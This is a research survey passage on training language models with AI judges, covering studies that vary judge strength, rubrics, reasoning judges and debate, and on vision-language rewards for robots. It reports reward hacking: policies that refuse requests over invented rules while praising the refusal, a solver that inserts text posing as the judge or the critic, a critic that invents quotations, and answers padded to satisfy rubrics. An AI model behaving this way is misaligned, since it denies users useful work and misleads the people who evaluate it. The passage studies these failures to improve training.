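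## Training experiments that change the judge

Planted errors show how a known flaw affects training, but real judges have flaws that nobody chose. To measure the effect of those flaws, several groups have trained the same policy with different judges and compared the results using a reference judgment that was not part of the reward. These experiments show the overall effect of changing the judge but rarely which property of the judge caused it, because models that differ in accuracy usually also differ in size, family and training.

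### A judge stronger than the teacher

In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues asked whether AI feedback was responsible for the gains that developers of open chatbots attributed to it. Many of those developers fine-tuned their models on ShareGPT, a collection of user prompts with answers by GPT-3.5, and then had the stronger GPT-4 judge pairs of answers. Because GPT-4 had no influence on the policy until the feedback step, any gain at that step could come from the method or simply from using a better model.

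To tell these apart, Sharma and colleagues also used the strong model as the teacher. They trained several open base models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek, on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT. In the imitation runs, a base model learned from the teacher's answers to all the prompts. In the RLAIF runs, it imitated the teacher on 10% of the prompts and learned from the judge's preferences, through DPO, on the other 90%. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy, because this worked better than two answers from the policy. They tested the finished models on AlpacaEval, where the score is the share of 805 prompts on which an AI evaluator prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

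With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than ten points over imitation alone, though Llama 7B gained far less from GPT-4's feedback. But models that only imitated GPT-4 or Claude did as well as the RLAIF models or better, whatever the base model. When one strong model was both teacher and judge, the feedback step added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback helps when the judge is more capable than the teacher.

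The same judge, with the same prompt, provided the training feedback and scored the models on AlpacaEval. This should have favoured RLAIF, which trains a policy to score well with that judge, so the success of imitation is more surprising. However, GPT-4 may also give a model that imitates it higher ratings because their writing is similar, and the study has no human ratings that could rule this out.

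Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a bandit, a toy problem in which a policy picks one of 100 actions, each with a fixed true reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of the rewards and the untrained student's on the 40th. The first policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the second, a judge with access to the true rewards labels 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, and a reward model learns from the labels. The second policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$.

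The imitator earns more on average, even though the judge had access to every true reward. The exact solution only rescales the student's own probabilities, so an action that the student almost never takes stays rare unless its score is very high. Such actions also hardly appear in the labelled pairs, so the reward model learns little about them. RLAIF could earn more than the imitator if the student sometimes picked actions above the 80th percentile. The toy problem does not fully explain the chatbot results, because every pair in the chatbot experiments included an answer from the teacher.

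To find out why Llama 7B had gained so little, Sharma and colleagues also trained it on pairs that contained Mistral 7B's answers, and trained Mistral on pairs that contained Llama's. The win rates in the table suggest that the base model was the reason.

| Model trained | On pairs with Llama's answers | On pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

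Changing the data changed each model's result by 2.6 points, which is close to the noise, while the two models were 23.5 points apart on either dataset. So the same judge and the same data can produce very different policies.

Later overviews accept the finding. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats it, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLAIF as a form of distillation, the transfer of a stronger model's abilities to a weaker one. That description does not fit every case, since *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that RLAIF has beaten supervised fine-tuning even when the judge was the same size as the policy, so there was no larger model to learn from. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026)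 reports that reinforcement learning without an AI judge improved the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters more than distillation did.

Sharma and colleagues warned against applying their result to human feedback. People may prefer long, careful answers that they would not bother to write, so their preferences can contain information that their demonstrations lack.

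### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues held the teacher and the policy fixed and changed only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts in one pair of runs and 19,806 science prompts in another. Each prompt had its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but only for evaluation.

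Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. It gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly denied credit in 6.8%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1%, gave undeserved credit in 4.8% and wrongly denied it in 3.2%. The gap was wider in science, where the weak judge agreed with the majority on 75.8% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

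These rates describe the untrained policy's answers. To see what the policy learned from the errors, Mahmoud and colleagues graded its answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps and calculated an *exploitation rate*. Let $N_{i,k} = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ on prompt $i$ now but did not at the previous check, and let $J_{i,k} = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ for the criterion's weight,

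$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

For example, if the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count toward the rate if even one panel member agrees with it.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answer. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

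The rate could rise without any reward hacking. Once a policy meets most of the easy criteria, few real gains remain, so a constant number of judge errors makes up a larger share of the new credits. This is probably not the main cause here, because the rate stayed flat under the strong judge. The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge also fell, from a peak of 0.379 to 0.360 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

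As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

| Training step | Score with weak judge | Score with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge peaked at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The weak judge still produced about 60% as much final improvement as the strong one. A weak judge can therefore be worth using if someone knows when to stop training, but in this case the judge's own scores did not show that the policy had passed its peak.

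Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits, and sorted the explanations into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge treated a claim as stated when the answer had at most implied it. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three types are systematic, and a policy can probably trigger them by mentioning many relevant points without committing to any.

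The study has one run for each combination of judge and subject, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between repeats. The panel may also miss some of the same problems that the training judges miss.

### Gaps in the rubric

To separate the effect of an incomplete rubric from that of judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three panel models to compare answers from the original model with those from the medical policy trained with the strong judge, once using the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

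The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers scored higher because criteria that reward the presence of something, such as naming at least three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might make. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

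HealthBench has a milder form of the same weakness, with 76.1% of its weight on presence, so it is useful for checking the judge but poor for checking the rubric. On its questions, the trained policy's official score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

Judge quality still mattered. With the weak judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. Even in the best of the four cases, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the evaluator had no rubric.

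The size of the effect depends partly on the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel. For the comparison without a rubric, they told it to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is close to a rubric itself and works against long answers. Nobody has checked whether doctors or patients would also prefer the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights or updating rubrics during training, but tested none of these.

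### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that give a score immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first. The reference model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general user prompts from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models then learned to reproduce those scores from about 164,000 examples. The judges without reasoning were trained only on the scores, while the reasoning judges were trained on the reference model's written reasoning and scores, and then further with reinforcement learning.

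Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference model score the policies on 1,000 new prompts. Nearly every policy ended up with almost full marks from the judge that trained it. The reference model's scores were very different:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference model | Reference model's view of the policies |
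|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Improve, then get much worse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Improve, then get much worse |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.99 | Improve, then get worse |
| 8B, shorter reasoning | 85.99 | Better on average than with very short reasoning |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Keep improving to very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Keep improving to very high scores |

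The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. Larger judges without reasoning led to higher peaks and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference model slightly less than the 14B judge did, yet the policies trained with it scored far higher.

The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused the request by citing invented rules and added text praising the refusal. They rewrote the reference model's instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked.

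It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and served as the evaluator on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. On the creative-writing half, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, but on the hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A version trained with a judge that compares pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. The other two policies did not reach this level.

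Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective because the policies trained with them achieved the aim of a high score from the reference model. By any ordinary standard, these policies were useless. A judge without reasoning has faults that the reference model doesn't share, so a policy that exploits them gets a lower score from the reference model. The reasoning judges apparently matched the reference model so closely that they had the same faults, and answers that exploited the judge also scored well with the reference model. An evaluation by a similar model cannot detect this kind of reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues found by reading the answers.

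*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter reference model was trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts, and their preferences between new pairs of stories were then used to train policies with DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference model more often at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced policies that the reference model rated higher in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the best rating was 961 Elo points (the scale used for chess players) without reasoning and 803 with it. The policy trained with the reasoning judge later fell to 501.

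The way the judges learned may explain the contradiction. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference model produced no reasoning, so the reasoning judges had to develop their own through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained this way, without imitation. In both studies, the judges that did best by the reference model's standard had learned to work the way it did. Raychev and colleagues changed the training method as well as the reasoning, so their result does not show that reasoning itself does harm.

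Neither comparison is about zero-shot judges. All the judges in the table above were trained on the task, and an untrained Qwen3 14B's agreement was only 41.73. Liu and colleagues report that an untrained reasoning judge improved the policies very little. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the policy trained with an untrained 4B judge that answered immediately peaked at a rating of only 476. When the judges reasoned first, the result was less clear, since at step 460 the untrained judge's policy was rated 542 and the trained judge's 501.

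### An opponent that argues with the policy

In the studies so far, a judge sees only the policy's answer. In a *debate*, a second model argues that the answer is wrong before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether this makes a weak judge harder to fool (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers so they could measure the true reward, but kept those answers out of training.

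The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The policy played both sides of the debate, writing a solution as the solver and attacking it as the critic. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that went to it, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$. For comparison, other runs trained the solver with the judge alone or with the true answers.

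| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points that separate the judge from the true answers, or about 45%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

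The results after the peak matter more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The solver had learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, so debate's practical advantage is larger than the two extra points suggest.

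Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A policy trained with this judge alone began to hack it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With both, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The solver's reply brought no benefit when the judge was at full strength.

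The critic also exploited the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The main runs therefore penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, the critic used capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them because doing so was rewarded.

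Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider much of this acceptable, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. But they worry that a short limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Explaining mistakes proved hard in a separate test, where Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well.

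Several simpler remedies failed. A judge that chose between two solutions was hacked faster than one that scored a single solution, and numbered steps lowered the solver's accuracy. Debate against a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than the judge alone. Debate has also not always reduced reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge. They suspect the problems in that study were too easy for the policy. These experiments did not test debate on tasks without a definite right answer, where AI judges are most needed.

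### How competent a judge has to be

Sharma and colleagues compared a judge's competence with the teacher's. If the teacher is as good as the judge, imitation may be enough. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve only 66.7% of the new problems, and the policy began slightly below that. With the judge's verdicts alone, the policy reached 72.6%, which it probably could not have done by imitating the judge. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, and a policy may have abilities that the judge's feedback brings out. A developer with access to a better model should still try it as a teacher first, since imitation is simpler.

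Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the policy is more capable than the judge, which is a common worry. But their test weakened the judge and left the policy unchanged, so the cause could be either the gap in capability or the judge's own lack of skill.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations with 12 pairings of policies and judges on school mathematics problems. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The zero-shot judges were given a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was right. Training with these judges did not measurably improve any policy's accuracy. The same training with correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly improve the smaller one's.

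Wang measured how far each judge had been fooled late in training, as the increase in its false-positive rate divided by the largest increase possible. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger capability advantage was fooled 3.5 times sooner, although it should have been fooled later if the gap were decisive.

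Twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. But other results also suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more than the gap. When Mahmoud and colleagues kept the weak medical judge and trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points each time. In Raychev and colleagues' study, larger judges that answered immediately continued to train better policies even when they were already larger than the policy. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so even a judge far more capable than the policy can be exploited.

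A judge's size doesn't reliably predict its accuracy under training either. Wang's judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters differed greatly by family. With the same policy, the Qwen judge reached 0.37, the Llama judge 0.67 and the OLMo judge 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge reduced the damage from an incomplete rubric but did not prevent it. Even when a judge applies the criteria accurately, a developer therefore still has to check whether the answers that score well are good by some standard outside the rubric. Better criteria do not make up for a weak judge either. When Liu and colleagues gave their 14B judge rubrics written by the reference model, its agreement rose by about two points, but the policies still hacked it.

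## Zero-shot visual rewards for simulated and real robots

Liu and colleagues had to read the answers of one of their highest-scoring chatbot policies to find out that it was useless. Robots are easier to check, because anyone can watch a video and see whether a robot opened a drawer. Since 2023, researchers have trained simulated and real robots with rewards from *vision-language models*, which take images or video as well as text. Often nobody had written a reward for the task before, so these experiments are among the best available tests of zero-shot reward models.

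### From one sentence to a reward

Rocamonde and colleagues based their reward on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the camera image and the task sentence. The image vector also reflects the floor, the lighting and everything else in view, and these can raise or lower the reward for no good reason. To reduce this effect, they added an optional *baseline prompt* that describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline prompt and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The corrected reward is

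$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

The reward is the ordinary cosine similarity when $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula projects the image onto the line, so the reward depends only on how far the scene has moved from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling".

In a made-up example with three coordinates, $b = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, $g = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the third coordinate represents the lighting. A kneeling robot in strange lighting has the vector (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), and a standing robot in more normal lighting has (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). Cosine similarity gives the kneeling robot 0.60 and the standing one 0.77, so the policy would learn to stand. Full projection gives them 0.998 and 0.968, correctly ranking the kneeling robot higher.

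The line may leave out something relevant, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. But tuning requires labels or a true reward to compare against, and a developer has neither on a new task.

### What the first humanoid learned

In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, using a single sentence to describe each and no baseline prompt. One of the authors then watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

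| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible in the simulator, so the reward model may not have caused that failure. Standing with crossed arms or with hands on hips looks much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the poses.

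The successes also depended on the graphics. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. In MountainCar, a classic exercise in which a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the default graphics and succeeded once the car and the mountain had textures. This is probably because abstract graphics are unlike the captioned pictures CLIP learned from.

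Model size mattered even more. Of the four CLIP models tested on kneeling, only the largest trained a robot that could kneel, and the other three had a success rate of 0%. These results are from 2023, and newer reward models process whole videos, but Rocamonde and colleagues' method of checking their reward is still useful.

### Checking a reward against labelled images

The simulator has no true reward for kneeling, and watching every trained policy is slow. So Rocamonde and colleagues also collected states for each task that a person had labelled as showing the goal or not. They compared these labels with CLIP's rewards using the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a measure by Gleave and colleagues. For a reward that depends only on the state the robot reaches, it is

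$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over the chosen states. The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Here is a hypothetical case with four images and two reward models:

| Image | Human label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, from the front | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
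| Kneeling, from the side | 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Standing | 0 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Lying down | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Model A has a correlation of 0.97 with the labels and a distance of 0.12. Model B gives the same four scores in a different order and has a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71. Doubling all of a model's scores or adding a constant to them leaves the distance unchanged, as it should, because neither changes which policy is best.

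The check needs no training run, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer could have used the distance to rank the CLIP models but not to tell which one was good enough. The distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, while success at kneeling jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest. Second, the result depends on which images are in the set, and a policy may find misleading poses that nobody thought to label.

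### Larger models and better prompts

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found the same benefit from size at Google DeepMind. Their agents had to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house, or open apps on an Android phone. The reward compares the goal with other possible goals. If $s$ is the image vector and $g$ the goal vector, the goal's share of the total similarity is

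$$p = \frac{e^{s\cdot g/\tau}}{\sum_{g'} e^{s\cdot g'/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the goal and its alternatives, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The agent earns 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. An image that vaguely matches every sentence therefore earns nothing. The price is that someone has to supply a list of alternatives, which in this case were other tasks known to be possible in the same environment.

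The models ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger ones classified recorded attempts in the house more accurately and trained better agents. The true reward rose along with the proxy reward, and Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, although longer training might have produced some. Prompts of the form "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe pictures rather than give instructions.

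### When similarity rewards the wrong behaviour

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a less encouraging result in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They trained agents in three games where the built-in reward is rare, and added a reward from a vision-language model for following step-by-step instructions. For comparison, they tried an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for seeing new things and uses no language.

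| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With visual reward, single frames | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With visual reward, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both visual rewards were worse than no extra reward, even though Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on expert play from the same games. They blame false positives, such as the rewards agents earned for falling off cliffs in Montezuma's Revenge, and trace them to two faults of cosine similarity. It depends too much on shared words, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar vectors although they lead to different outcomes. It is also largely insensitive to the order of steps and to whether all of them were completed. An agent told to switch off a machine and then repair it can earn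 a high reward for doing the repair first or doing only half the job. When Huang and colleagues reversed videos, negated instructions or cut off half of a two-part task, the similarity stayed high.

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They treat the extra reward as an estimate of how near the agent is to its goal. The agent loses some guidance when the estimate is too low, but when it is too high, the agent moves on before completing a step and has to come back later. They prove that false positives, unlike false negatives, raise an upper limit on the resulting loss, though a higher limit need not mean a larger loss.

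Huang and colleagues also tested this by adding one kind of error at a time to an error-free reward. False positives lowered the score more than false negatives, but the comparison was uneven. The false-negative version removed a percentage of the correct rewards, while the false-positive version added small false rewards over the same percentage of the whole map, which has far more places than goals. They acknowledge that very sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives. The planted triggers in arithmetic are stronger evidence that systematic false positives are dangerous.

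To fix this, they give the visual reward only once per instruction and only above a strict threshold, and they reduce it for instructions that the model marks as fulfilled too often. With the single-frame model, these changes tripled the score in Minigrid but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. The exploration bonus alone scored higher in both games.

### Tests on tasks left out of training

If similarity is a poor guide to progress, fine-tuning on robot videos might help. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, tested whether any benefit carries over to new tasks. They fine-tuned SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, on expert demonstrations from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They then tested it on three Meta-World tasks left out of the training data: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

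For each of the three tasks, the models were given 10,000 pairs of moments from random and clumsy attempts and had to pick the moment in each pair with the higher true reward. The original SigLIP2 was right 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best of six fine-tuning methods reached 68.9%. It was also the simplest, training the model to place late images of a demonstration closer to the instruction than early ones. In a second test, Roy and colleagues checked whether the reward rises during a successful demonstration. The best methods passed for the button and the drawer, but all of them failed for the door. Roy and colleagues didn't train any policies with these rewards, so it is unclear whether 68.9% accuracy would be enough for a policy to learn from.

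### Making failures out of successful videos

A reward model has to recognise failure, but most public robot videos show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started with Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and created failure examples by keeping the videos but changing the instructions, a method called *counterfactual relabelling*. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows success for the original instruction, partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and complete failure if it is to clean the pot.

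To produce the new instructions, GPT-5 mini first describes the video and plans instructions for which the video would deserve 1, 2, 3 or 4 points out of 5. A small Qwen3 model then writes them out, and GPT-5 mini rejects sets that do not fit the scoring rules. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also cut successful videos short, so that the robot stops before it has finished. They also added recordings from RoboArena, in which people had scored the progress of real robot policies, including many genuine failures.

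They trained two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, on 45,072 examples. A separate test set of 2,831 examples, RoboRewardBench, covers 14 types of robot. No task description appears in both sets, and a person checked every test label. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

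If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table gives the errors of some of the 22 models tested.

| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
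| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The models' errors varied widely between datasets. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one Berkeley dataset, at 0.395, but its error was 1.491 on a Korean dataset in which the robot pushes and turns objects without gripping them. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 to 1.366. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. A low average error therefore does not show that a model can judge a particular new robot or task.

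The artificial failures may also have made the benchmark easier for models trained on them, because the benchmark's datasets other than RoboArena contain failures made by the same process. Training on these examples lowered the 4B model's overall error from 1.450 to 0.845. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without them. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues instead conclude that RoboArena covers too few situations and that the artificial failures supply the missing variety.

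All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. Newer work on the same problem includes *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably vision-language models judge robot success, and *RoboJev* (2026), an open model that makes such judgments.

### From accuracy to a trained robot

Before building the benchmark, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues checked whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better robot policy. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on three simulated tasks and saved versions at different stages. They measured each version's error on new attempts at these tasks and trained a policy using that version as the reward model. The reward models' accuracy and the policies' success had a correlation of 0.83.

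This is good evidence that accuracy on recorded attempts matters, but only for tasks the reward model has trained on. The versions also came from a single base model, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes. Models from different developers can have the same average error but very different false positives, because average error counts scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low.

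In the same experiments, policies learned much faster from a model that scored partial progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. A five-point progress scale worked about as well as a continuous one.

The real-robot test used a WidowX arm on two tasks that were absent from RoboReward's training data, although the data included thousands of examples with the same type of arm. A policy already trained on demonstrations was trained further on each task with one of three rewards. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

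| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly useful, and the order of the results matches the benchmark. The gap between RoboReward and the human reward was five trials on the first task and two on the second, but its true size is uncertain with so few trials. A general model's usefulness can vary a lot between tasks. Gemini's rewards trained a fairly good policy for opening the drawer but barely improved the policy for the monkey task.

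### Learning from a million attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to the shortage of labelled failures. Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration, because one can assume that the robot is halfway done when half of the time has passed. This assumption doesn't work for a failed attempt, where the robot may make progress and then undo it. But one can still rank a success above a failure at the same task without giving either an exact score.

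Robometer therefore learns from both kinds of label, predicting progress in successful videos and which of two videos shows the better attempt. Some pairs contrast a success with a real failure, and others contrast videos made for different instructions. A third type uses a successful video with part of it played backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. The training data contain over a million attempts by 21 types of robot.

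Liang and colleagues report that Robometer achieved a 32% relative improvement over earlier reward models in telling successes from poorer attempts in scenes outside the training data. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative in each type of experiment.

### Judging attempts that never happened

Training on a real robot is slow, so some researchers train the policy inside a *world model*, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each movement. The reward model then scores generated videos, which adds a new source of false positives because the generator may show a cup landing in a pot when the real cup would have fallen on the floor.

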